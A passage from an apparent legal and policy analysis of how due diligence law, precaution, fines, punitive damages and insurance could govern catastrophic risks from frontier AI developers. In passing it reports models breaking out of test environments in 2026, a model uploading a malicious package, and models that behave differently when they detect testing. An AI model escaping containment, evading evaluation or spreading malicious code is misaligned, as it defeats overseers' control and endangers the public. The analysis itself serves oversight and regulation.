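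A single process for both kinds of harm would be most useful where the same fault can cause both. A reckless model might delete one customer's files and later attack a power grid. The deletion may be the developer's only warning, but SB 53 does not require the developer to treat it as an incident.

### What due diligence lacks

A due diligence statute written for factories and suppliers has no capability thresholds. A judge could ask whether a developer took reasonable measures, but would have to work out from scratch which test results should have prevented a release. The EU Code at least makes developers set measurable risk tiers in advance.

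No statute sets a standard biological weapons test with a pass mark. Article 55 obliges developers to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code contains detailed guidance on how to conduct them. The American laws let the company choose its own methods.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are a clearer advantage of frontier AI laws. An annual vigilance plan is far too slow if a model is attacking real systems. A duty to report within 24 or 72 hours gives other developers and the authorities a chance to respond while the danger continues.

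The Illinois audits would narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what anyone checking it knows. A claimant in court usually sees only what the developer publishes or a judge makes it disclose. An auditor with access to records can compare the framework with what staff actually did, although the developer still hires the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a shift from transparency to verification.

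### Routes for joining them

The quickest route in the EU is through the due diligence guidelines that the Commission must issue by July 2027. The Commission could advise that a framework under the Code of Practice is good evidence of diligence on the risks it covers, and set out what the developer must add on consultation, remediation and present harm. This needs no new legislation, but the guidelines cannot bind courts and would not apply to developers below the CSDDD's turnover threshold.

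Member states could go further when they write the directive into national law, which they must do by July 2028. France, for example, might use the directive's permission for product-specific rules to require consultation before a frontier model is released. A developer could then face different rules in different countries, and it would probably argue that the AI Act does not allow such national requirements.

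Amending the AI statutes would avoid the problem of company size, because those statutes set their thresholds at least partly by computing power. Legislators could add a duty of reasonable care, a remediation plan and a right for affected people to seek an injunction. In the EU, the Code can be revised without amending the Act, but a revision could not create new rights to sue.

Politics is the main obstacle in the United States. California's governor vetoed a duty of reasonable care, and all three states left out a right for private parties to sue. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Pozza and colleagues describe New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state rules with a federal one. Officials must review SB 53 each year, but they will advise only on its definitions of frontier models and developers, so the review is unlikely to lead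 to due diligence.

Anyone with a legitimate interest can already complain to an OECD National Contact Point that a company has not followed the OECD guidelines, including their advice on due diligence. The company can even be an American developer with little business in Europe. Each government that adheres to the guidelines must run such an office. The office decides whether the complaint deserves examination, offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end. It cannot order compensation or stop a release, and the company may refuse to take part.

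A case about surveillance software shows how this might work for AI. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the UK contact point about Gamma International, alleging that Bahrain had used the company's software against activists. The contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but its 2015 statement criticised the company for having no human rights policy and no adequate due diligence.

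A complaint about a frontier model could likewise focus on missing precautions, without proving that anyone had misused the model. The complainant could check the developer's precautions against the steps listed in the OECD's AI guidance. Two years is a long time to wait for a non-binding statement, but the complaint might still expose a gap that a regulator or investor could act on.

### The case against joining them

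A developer that operates in both the EU and the United States may soon have to report the same serious incident to the AI Office and three American states, under different definitions and deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, but Pozza and colleagues call New York's law "another unique state standard". A due diligence law would add another plan, and perhaps another authority to review it. Staff who understand biological or cyber risk are scarce, and rewriting documents for different regulators would leave them less time to work on the model.

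Much of this duplication is avoidable. SB 53 lets developers publish the required information within a larger document, such as a system card. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reporting under a federal law if the federal requirements are at least as strict. The Illinois law also has provisions for working alongside other regimes. A due diligence law could accept the same framework, test results and incident reports.

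A due diligence law should accept frameworks written under AI laws as evidence, but not as a complete defence. If such a framework automatically satisfied the due diligence duty, a developer could meet both laws with a document full of discretionary promises, and the due diligence law would add nothing.

Divided responsibility is harder to avoid. The AI Office has technical specialists, while the authorities that will supervise the CSDDD in each member state may have few. If both can examine a dangerous model, each may assume that the other is doing so. They may also disagree, for example if a due diligence authority tells a developer to publish more of its risk map when the AI Office wants the same details kept secret. California already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law.

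Legislators could give the AI regulator final authority over tests, thresholds and security, and leave consultation, remediation and harms the AI laws don't cover to the due diligence authority. This boundary would still cause disputes, because engineers can judge how well a safeguard works, but whether it is adequate also depends on how much danger other people should have to accept, which is not an engineering question.

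## Where does the cycle fail for rare harms of very large scale?

The cycle is weakest at assessing the risk, the step on which the others depend. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a model will cause mass death, and a developer cannot learn it from experience, because even one such event would be too many. Evidence about near misses and individual safeguards can partly make up for the missing data, but even a perfect estimate would not determine how much risk is acceptable. A duty to take reasonable measures sets no maximum, so a legislator would have to set one.

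### When nobody knows the probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. In his terms, people face a risk when they know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when the situation is so unusual that no such group exists, so an insurer cannot price it as it can a risk.

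Rogge (2022), in *Risk, Uncertainty and the Future of Corporate Human Rights Due Diligence*, applies the concepts of risk and uncertainty to companies' human rights duties and treats them as two ends of a scale. In one example, a mining company's chief lawyer had to decide whether to call in state security forces against Indigenous families occupying disputed land. He could not have used statistics to work out how likely violence was. The forces violently removed the families. Rogge thinks the violence was arguably foreseeable, even though nobody could have put a number on its likelihood beforehand.

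A frontier developer's hazards lie all along this scale. Data breaches are common enough for an insurer to study, but there is no record of pandemics that began with a model's help. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change.

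Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction, because anyone can express a belief as a probability. But two honest experts may then give very different numbers, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose a model might cause an event that kills a million people:

| Estimated chance per year | Average deaths per year | Justified spending on prevention, at $10 million per life |
| --- | --- | --- |
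| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $100 million a year |

A developer that switched from the first estimate to the second would cut the expected toll by 99% without making anyone safer. It would also have a financial reason to prefer the second.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Even if a court cannot disprove an estimate, it can ask how reliable the argument behind it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

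P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the experts are right, and the second covers the case where they have made a mistake. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term alone is one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the published figure.

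The same formula applies to the AI example. Suppose the developer claims a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that its safety argument has a serious flaw that makes the real risk 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109 deaths a year. Over nine-tenths of that total comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Safety arguments for frontier models rest on a much younger science. Even in physics, very small probability estimates deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review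 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10^-40. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be far larger.

Allowing for error in a risk estimate of one in a billion nearly always raises it, because the true risk could be much higher but only barely lower. With an estimate of 50%, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher.

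The formula still requires guesswork, because nobody knows the exact chance that an argument is flawed. But it implies that a court should give more weight to an independent evaluator's analysis than to extra precision in the developer's own, because a second argument that uses different methods and data reduces the chance that both are wrong. A developer that calls a catastrophe impossible needs this check too, since that claim also depends on its argument being right.

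A developer cannot avoid estimating the risk, because releasing a model and holding it back are both decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers who warned of disaster had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Rogge similarly concludes that uncertainty should not paralyse companies, and recommends a range of credible estimates drawn from research, scenario planning and consultation. A due diligence law could require developers to give such a range, explain it, and show that their precautions would be adequate at the upper end. Developers would then gain less from choosing a convenient number.

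### What a clean record proves

Companies usually improve their due diligence by learning from harm. A clothing brand, for example, hears about a locked fire exit from a complaint or an injured worker, fixes it, and checks its other factories. An AI developer would learn from a catastrophe only when it was too late, and until then may be tempted to treat the absence of one as evidence of safety.

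Such evidence is weak, and a short calculation shows how weak. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Therefore *np* is about 3, and:

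*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the yearly rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* years. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in that time.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate still compatible with the record |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% (calculated exactly, because *p* is not small) |
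| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A developer would therefore need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that its yearly rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ten developers could show the same in 300 years by pooling their records, but only if their operations were comparable throughout. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's record is about a system that may no longer be in use.

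A developer can count conversations instead of years when assessing a harm that any conversation could cause, such as bad medical advice, because people hold millions of conversations every day. But very few users may be both willing and able to carry out a biological attack, and a billion harmless conversations would not show what happens when one of those users seeks help.

A dangerous technology can also look safe for a long time. If an event that kills a million people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, which is a terrible risk, there is still a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The record will never show a human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

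### Near misses as a substitute

Airlines face a milder form of this problem, because crashes are rare. They study near misses, events that could have been disasters if a safeguard had failed or luck had been worse. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests in 2026 are obvious candidates for similar study in AI. Developers can also track leading indicators, measurements that tend to worsen before harm occurs. Examples include how long testers need to get past a safeguard, how long staff take to notice an unauthorised connection, and how many known faults remain open.

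Near misses are far more frequent than catastrophes, so a developer can learn from them within months. But it can't work out the catastrophe rate from them alone, because that rate equals the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. A developer can count the near misses but not measure this chance. After four near misses and no catastrophe, the chance could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence). Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe.

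A more useful approach is to test each safeguard separately. An attacker might have to get past three: the model's refusal, a monitoring team, and a laboratory supplier that questions the order. If each fails at most one time in ten, and the failures are independent, an attack gets past all three at most once in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, 30 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than about one time in ten. Ninety tests could then support the one-in-1,000 figure, which would otherwise take thousands, though the overall confidence falls to about 86%.

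This depends heavily on the failures being independent. A single cause can defeat several safeguards, as when a thief steals the weights and runs the model without refusals or monitoring. If such a shared failure has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1 in 100, however well each safeguard did in its own tests. Tests are also less informative when a model can tell it is being tested.

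Near misses are therefore most valuable for exposing false assumptions. Anthropic's incidents showed that a model could mistake the real internet for a simulation while the people running the test failed to notice the open connection. Any risk calculation that treated those two errors as unrelated would have been wrong.

A raw count of near misses can mislead, because it may rise when monitoring improves or fall when staff stop reporting. Punishing companies for every near miss would discourage reporting. A regulator would do better to penalise failures to report or investigate near misses, and to require developers to share what they learn. California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident would leave out many near misses.

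### How much risk is reasonable?

A developer could do all this well and still leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death each year. It may still have met its due diligence duty, because the duty permits residual risk, meaning the risk left after reasonable precautions.

Some residual risk is unavoidable. Knight observed that a society could spend all its resources on reducing uncertainty, so "it is a question of how far to go". Rogge considers this the central question for due diligence law and finds no definitive answer. Rogge bases the duty on an ethical imperative not to leave grave misfortune to chance when people can reasonably avoid it, and accepts that "reasonably" limits what the duty can achieve.

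That limit is tolerable in a factory, where an accident that happens despite good precautions is terrible, but the owner can still compensate the victims and improve the precautions. Reasonableness gives much less guidance when the residual risk is extinction, because no one would be left to correct a standard that was too low. Neither the UN Guiding Principles nor the EU directive states what chance of extinction is tolerable.

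Regulators of other hazards have set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, limits the risk of death that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year, and treats a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Its guideline for large accidents treats an event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the risk is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

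The choice between these measures matters a great deal for AI. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over eight billion people, gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million, well within the range that the British regulator considers broadly acceptable. Yet the event is five times as likely as the guideline allows for an accident that kills only 50. A limit for catastrophic risk would therefore have to apply to the event as a whole, because each person's risk is very small when a danger is spread over everyone.

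If the limit for large accidents became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed a million people would have to be rarer than 1 in 100 million a year. By the rule of three, an operating record would have to cover at least 300 million years to demonstrate this. A calculation might produce a probability that low, but the chance of an error in the calculation would be much higher.

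A fixed limit is therefore more useful as a target for designers than as a standard for a court to verify. The regulator could translate it into checkable requirements. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of a safety goal without a probability: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A similar rule for AI might require that no single fault can let a model reach outside systems. Anthropic's test environments would have failed this requirement, because one misconfiguration was enough to let a model reach outside systems.

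A legislator could instead prohibit anyone from publishing the weights of a model that gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Applying the prohibition would not require estimating how likely an attack was, though it would still require testing what the model could do.

| Rule | What a court examines | Main weakness for catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable measures | Whether the precautions were good enough, given what the company knew or should have known | Sets no maximum risk |
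| Fixed limit | Whether the estimated risk is below a number | Nobody can verify a very small number |
| Prohibition | Whether the company did the forbidden thing | Misses dangers the legislator did not foresee, and may block useful work |

A prohibition works best where the danger is familiar and the conduct is easy to recognise, as in the pathogen example. A prohibition against misalignment is harder to draft. A rule that no developer may lose control of a model forbids a result, so a court can apply it only after the result has occurred. The duty of reasonable measures is better suited to unfamiliar dangers because it requires the developer to look for them.

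The three rules can therefore work together, but only the legislator can legitimately choose the limit. If the law sets no limit, each developer decides for everyone else how much danger is acceptable, and it has a strong commercial interest in that decision.

### Can a company manage rights as risks?

Some critics object to protecting rights through risk management at all. *Human Rights Due Diligence as Risk Management* (Fasterling, 2016) contrasts the risk to people's rights with what companies often call social risk. Social risk is the power of people who view a company negatively to reduce its value, for example through protests or boycotts.

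Fasterling argues that the two are incompatible, because they call for different analyses at every step. For a frontier developer, the difference might look like this:

| Step | Managing social risk | Managing human rights risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Who could damage the company? | Whom could the model harm? |
| Measure | Expected loss of value | Gravity of the harm to people |
| Reduce | Any measure that protects value, including public relations | Only measures that prevent or reduce the harm |

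The future victims of a pandemic have no power over a developer, since nobody knows who they are. A company that measured only social risk would overlook them unless regulators or journalists took up their cause.

Advocates often tell companies that risks to people eventually become risks to the business, because abuses lead to strikes, lawsuits and lost customers. Rogge doubts that this always happens. The claim is particularly weak for rare catastrophes. A developer may profit for years from a dangerous model without paying anything for the risk, and even in a disaster it could lose no more than it owns.

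Rogge also distinguishes people who take risks voluntarily from people who bear them involuntarily. Shareholders choose to invest in the hope of profit, and centuries of business law protect them against bad luck. People living near a mine often have neither that choice nor that protection. With catastrophic AI risk, the involuntary group includes people who have never used an AI model.

Fasterling's solution is to make respect for human rights a corporate goal that determines strategy. Safety could then change which models a frontier developer trains and when it releases them. Fasterling acknowledges that the argument is conceptual rather than empirical. A court would also find it hard to tell whether a company had really adopted such a goal. Observable decisions, such as a postponed launch, would be better evidence than a mission statement.

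The method can also fail in companies with good intentions. In *Securing human rights through risk-management methods*, Mares examined the UN Guiding Principles, the standards of the World Bank and its private-sector arm, and a small sample of projects, complaints and company reports. Mares found that none of them adequately explains what to do about residual impacts on people's rights, and warned that relying heavily on procedures encourages symbolic compliance. An AI developer could complete every procedure without reducing the danger.

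Mares proposes adding "reduction at source" to the method. In AI, this would presumably favour leaving dangerous biological material out of a model's training data rather than training the model on it and filtering the answers. The sample covered mines and development projects, so it is not direct evidence about AI companies.

Linis-Dinco rejects the language of risk altogether, warning that it can lead people to accept violations for the sake of a "better future". Many frontier developers are open to this criticism because they justify the dangers of AI by its future benefits. But a law that excluded probabilities could not deal with catastrophic risk, since the harm has not happened and may never happen. The more practical lesson is to prevent companies from trading one group's lives for another group's gains without an outside check.

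### Is exposure to risk already a violation?

If someone points a revolver with 1,000 chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, most people would say the shooter has wronged the stranger, even if the gun does not fire and the stranger never finds out. On this view, a developer that exposes people to a chance of death without good reason infringes their rights even if nothing happens.

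Driving is a counterexample, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk of death, yet hardly anyone thinks that careful driving violates pedestrians' right to life. If every tiny risk counted as a violation, almost any activity would be forbidden. The driver differs from the shooter because driving is useful, most people share the benefits, and drivers must take precautions.

These considerations support a middle position: imposing a risk infringes a right when the risk is substantial or when the person imposing it has no adequate justification. Frontier AI has some of the features that justify the risks of driving, since many people benefit from it. But the benefits are unequal, and the people exposed to the risks have had little say in the precautions.

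The middle position, however, can fail when a small risk is spread across many people. A risk of 1 in 8 million is much smaller than the risk most pedestrians face from traffic. A court that considered each person's claim separately might therefore conclude that nobody's right was at stake, even though the developer's model would kill 1,000 people a year on average. The court would have to consider the claims together to take those deaths into account.

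International law partly supports the idea that a threat can be enough to create a duty. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), the UN Human Rights Committee said in a 2019 comment that a state can violate the right to life by failing to address a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir, but in both cases it ruled after an explosion or flood had occurred. When a particular person is in danger, the court has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of "a real and immediate risk".

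Due diligence law can largely avoid this dispute because it covers potential harm. A court can order better precautions without first deciding that the developer has already violated anyone's rights. The dispute matters more if someone who has not been hurt asks for compensation.

### Precaution as a duty of states

The precautionary principle allows action without a reliable estimate of how likely the harm is. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

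Druzin and colleagues use this principle to argue that states must regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Precaution has spread from environmental treaties to public health and biotechnology, and has become a general principle of international law.
2. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. This includes threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
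3. The protective duty covers grave dangers that are uncertain or not yet imminent.
4. AI may pose such a danger, so states must assess it and regulate the companies that create it, for example through licensing and supervision.

The second step is the strongest, because human rights bodies have applied the duty to industrial accidents, disease and natural disasters. The first is more controversial. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative international ruling on the principle's general status, and that one scholar limits its reach in general international law to the environment.

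The third step also has a gap. The Human Rights Committee expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders that Australia had not protected them from rising seas. The committee considered threats 10 to 15 years ahead but did not find a violation of the right to life. The case shows that the committee can consider a distant threat, but that is not enough to support the argument.

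Some opponents of AI regulation argue that AI's benefits are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Waiting makes sense if a clear warning is likely to arrive in time, but less so if the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself, or if companies have by then published models that nobody can withdraw.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle as paralysing, because both action and inaction carry risks. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, and recommends the least costly measures that achieve the purpose.

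A related worry is that precaution has no stopping point. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who threatens to cause a disaster unless you hand over your wallet. If the disaster is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that AI is different because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is fair for the estimates many experts give, but a legislator would still need to require a credible route to harm, so that an imagined disaster could not trigger a duty by itself.

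It also matters who has to prove what. On a weak reading, precaution only permits a state to regulate before the evidence is complete. Even this is useful, because EU courts have upheld restrictions on that basis when companies challenged them. On a strong reading, the developer must show that its model is safe. Druzin and colleagues favour the strong reading for AI because the developer holds most of the information, and they would withhold approval until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood".

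Taken literally, that condition would ban frontier models indefinitely, because nobody fully understands them and no record could prove that a catastrophe is sufficiently rare. Someone who thinks the risk is high may welcome this. A legislator who wants to allow some models would need a standard of proof that a careful developer can meet, such as independent tests of each safeguard and evidence that there is no single point of failure.

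### Does precaution bind companies?

Druzin and colleagues accept that international human rights law does not bind developers directly. It places its obligations on states. If their argument is right, it requires governments to pass legislation, which would then bind developers. France's constitution has its own precautionary principle, but that also applies to public authorities and concerns damage to the environment.

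The closest thing to a precautionary rule for companies is in the OECD (2023) guidelines for multinational enterprises. Under the guidelines, companies should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. They should also take human health and safety into account. The OECD (2023) commentary explains that this is how the precautionary approach should work "at the level of enterprises".

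The rule appears only in the guidelines' chapter on the environment. The chapter on science and technology recommends risk-based due diligence but does not mention scientific uncertainty. The guidelines therefore give clearer advice on precaution to a chemical company that might poison a river than to an AI developer whose model might help start a pandemic. No obvious principle justifies this difference, which probably reflects the environmental origins of precaution.

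Ordinary due diligence already covers part of the gap, because the OECD commentary extends it to reasonably foreseeable misuse. A danger can be foreseeable even when its probability is unknown, as it was when the mining company decided to rely on security forces. Frontier developers would struggle to argue that biological misuse is unforeseeable, because their own safety frameworks discuss it.

An express precautionary rule would still help, because a developer can admit that misuse is foreseeable but argue that it needs better evidence before it pays for expensive safeguards. Legislators could remove that excuse by extending the OECD's environmental rule to threats of mass death. The rule requires only cost-effective measures, which would address some of Sunstein's concerns, but it would not specify how safe a model must be.

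Such a rule would matter most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can hardly add a safeguard afterwards. The OECD commentary makes the general point that companies may lose influence over what happens to a product after they sell it, so preventive action "may be particularly important prior to and at the point of sale".

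## Could courts, regulators and damages enforce the duty?

Courts and regulators could enforce a due diligence duty against a frontier developer, but most of that enforcement would have to happen before a catastrophe. Damages are a weak deterrent because the largest harms would cost far more than any developer could pay. Injunctions and supervision do not depend on a company's assets, but lawsuits have taken years, and a developer may release a new model every few months.

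### A debt nobody could pay

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €50 billion and €100 billion in assets it could sell to pay victims. The turnover is realistic, since Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter. If the developer's model contributed to a million deaths and a court valued each life at €3 million, the damages would be €3 trillion.

| | Amount | Share of the harm |
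| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine under the CSDDD (3% of turnover) | €1.5 billion | 0.05% |
| Everything the developer owns | €100 billion | 3.3% |
| The harm | €3,000 billion | 100% |

Damages encourage care by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This developer could afford to pay damages for about 33,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost it no more than one that killed 40,000.

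Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't fully compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a company tends to take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs €400 million a year and halves the yearly chance of this catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It prevents €1.5 billion of expected harm a year (0.0005 × €3 trillion), but saves the developer only €50 million in expected damages (0.0005 × €100 billion). A developer that considered only damages would not pay for it.

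The developer's shares might be worth much more than €100 billion, but most of that value could disappear after the disaster, just when the victims needed it.

Extinction is the extreme case, because no claimant or court would remain. Managers have other reasons to avoid it, including their own survival, but those reasons have little effect on managers who underestimate the danger.

### Fines before the harm

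The amended CSDDD caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. A comparison by the environmental law group ClientEarth shows that the 2024 version required each member state to set its maximum fine at 5% or more.

A fine of €1.5 billion is trivial beside €3 trillion, but it may deter better than damages because a supervisor can impose it before anyone is hurt. Damages would follow only if the catastrophe happened, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year. If the supervisor could impose the maximum fine each year for omitting the €400 million precaution, and had more than a 27% chance of discovering the omission, the precaution would cost less than the expected fine. With a 5% maximum, a 16% chance would be enough.

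This calculation probably overstates the effect of fines, because it assumes the maximum and supervisors often impose less. Supervisors also need enough expertise to notice that a precaution is missing.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

A court could also make a developer pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident occurs. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses such a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. If a model caused a harm correlated with an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded might be such an accident, because the direct damage was small but the behaviour could be disastrous elsewhere.

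The award for each smaller accident would have to be *pH*/*q*, where *p* is the yearly chance of catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *q* is the yearly chance of the smaller accident. The developer would then pay *pH* a year on average, which equals the expected harm from catastrophe. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, *H* is €3 trillion and *q* is 1 in 10, the award is €30 billion, which the developer could pay even though it could never pay the full €3 trillion.

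The formula depends on *p*, which nobody knows. If the jury believed an expert who put it at 1 in 100,000, the award would fall to €300 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the Due Process Clause, the part of the US Constitution that limits excessive punitive damages. It adds that accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that a large award after one would give developers little guidance on which precautions to take.

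The law firm Garrigues notes that the EU's CSDDD entitles victims to full but not excessive compensation, which seems to leave little room for punitive damages. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents.

### Compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable to outsiders for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Claimants would not have to prove fault. The law would limit the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance, so that money would be available when victims needed it.

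Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They would study how accidents happen, monitor their customers, advise on preventing losses and even lobby for stricter rules. An insurer that had to pay for damage caused by a model's escape would have good reason to ask whether anyone had checked the test environment's internet connection.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap helps victims receive money quickly but does nothing to limit the harm itself.

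*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that insurers could cover all or most of a $20 billion liability. The million deaths in the example would cost well over 100 times as much. If the law capped liability at $20 billion, a start-up with few assets would stand to lose more than before, but a developer with €100 billion would stand to lose less. Any gain in safety at the richer developer would have to come from the insurer's supervision.

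A government could insure the remainder, as some already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours charging developers in advance according to the risk they create. In the example, the correct charge would be €3 billion a year (0.001 × €3 trillion). Halving the risk would save the developer €1.5 billion a year, so the €400 million precaution would then be worth buying.

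A government couldn't pay claims after an extinction either, but the charge would still discourage dangerous conduct because the developer would pay it beforehand, in effect as a tax on risk. Setting the rate would again require an estimate of *p*, and developers would lobby for a low one. Trout accepts that liability and insurance are no substitute for regulation.

### The removal of Article 29(1)

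As adopted in 2024, Article 29(1) of the CSDDD required every member state to make companies liable for damage caused by breaches of the directive's core duties. Omnibus I removed that requirement in 2026, so victims can now sue only if national law gives them a claim. If a national court holds a company liable, the victim is still entitled to full compensation.

According to ClientEarth, Omnibus I also removed the guarantee that the directive's standard of care would apply. Courts often decide claims about harm abroad under foreign law, which may contain no comparable duty. A Paris court rejected Yves Rocher's argument based on Turkish law, but a similar argument might succeed in a country whose parliament has been less clear than France's about protecting people abroad. The same omission by a developer could also lead to damages under French law but not under Germany's supply chain act.

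Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to provide for civil liability anyway, because private lawsuits have advantages that public enforcement lacks. Rühl also wants states to ensure that victims can effectively pursue damages in European courts.

Rühl writes about global supply chains, where compensation can make a difference to the people harmed, but it would make much less difference after a million deaths. Civil liability would still be useful for catastrophic risk, because someone who sues over a small accident may uncover a fault that a supervisor missed. A state that kept only public enforcement would lose that source of information.

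### The Cisco ruling in the United States

American law has moved in the same direction. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement, sued the technology company Cisco over surveillance technology that they alleged had allowed the Chinese government to identify and apprehend them. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law.

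On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that courts may not create new causes of action (legal bases for a lawsuit) under that statute. The six justices in the majority held that only Congress can create one. Without one, Cisco could not be liable for helping others to violate international law. The plaintiffs also invoked a 1991 act that lets torture victims sue, but only someone who "subjects" another person to torture. The court refused to extend this to people who help the torturer.

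Cope (2026) concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* that plaintiffs can no longer use the 1789 statute against technology companies that aid abuses, unless Congress changes the law. A foreign victim therefore could not sue an American developer under it for a model that had helped a government commit atrocities. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the court had never created a cause of action under the statute and had already excluded most conduct abroad.

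The court found it decisive that the torture act does not mention those who aid torture. An American due diligence law would therefore need to state expressly who may sue and whether a developer is liable when a customer causes the harm.

Ordinary negligence claims remain available. Kierans and colleagues emphasise that American courts judge a company by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Frontier developers therefore could not defend a missing precaution just by showing that competitors had omitted it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can also influence what a court considers reasonable.

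### UN standards in ordinary tort law

The Dutch case against Shell goes further. The environmental group Milieudefensie relied on a general article of the Dutch Civil Code that requires people to act with proper care towards others, even where no specific rule applies.

In that case the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) used human rights to interpret this standard. The court held that although human rights primarily bind governments, the values behind them also help define what private parties owe each other. It also considered the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines, both of which Shell had endorsed. It concluded that a company can have a duty to limit its emissions even if no regulation requires it.

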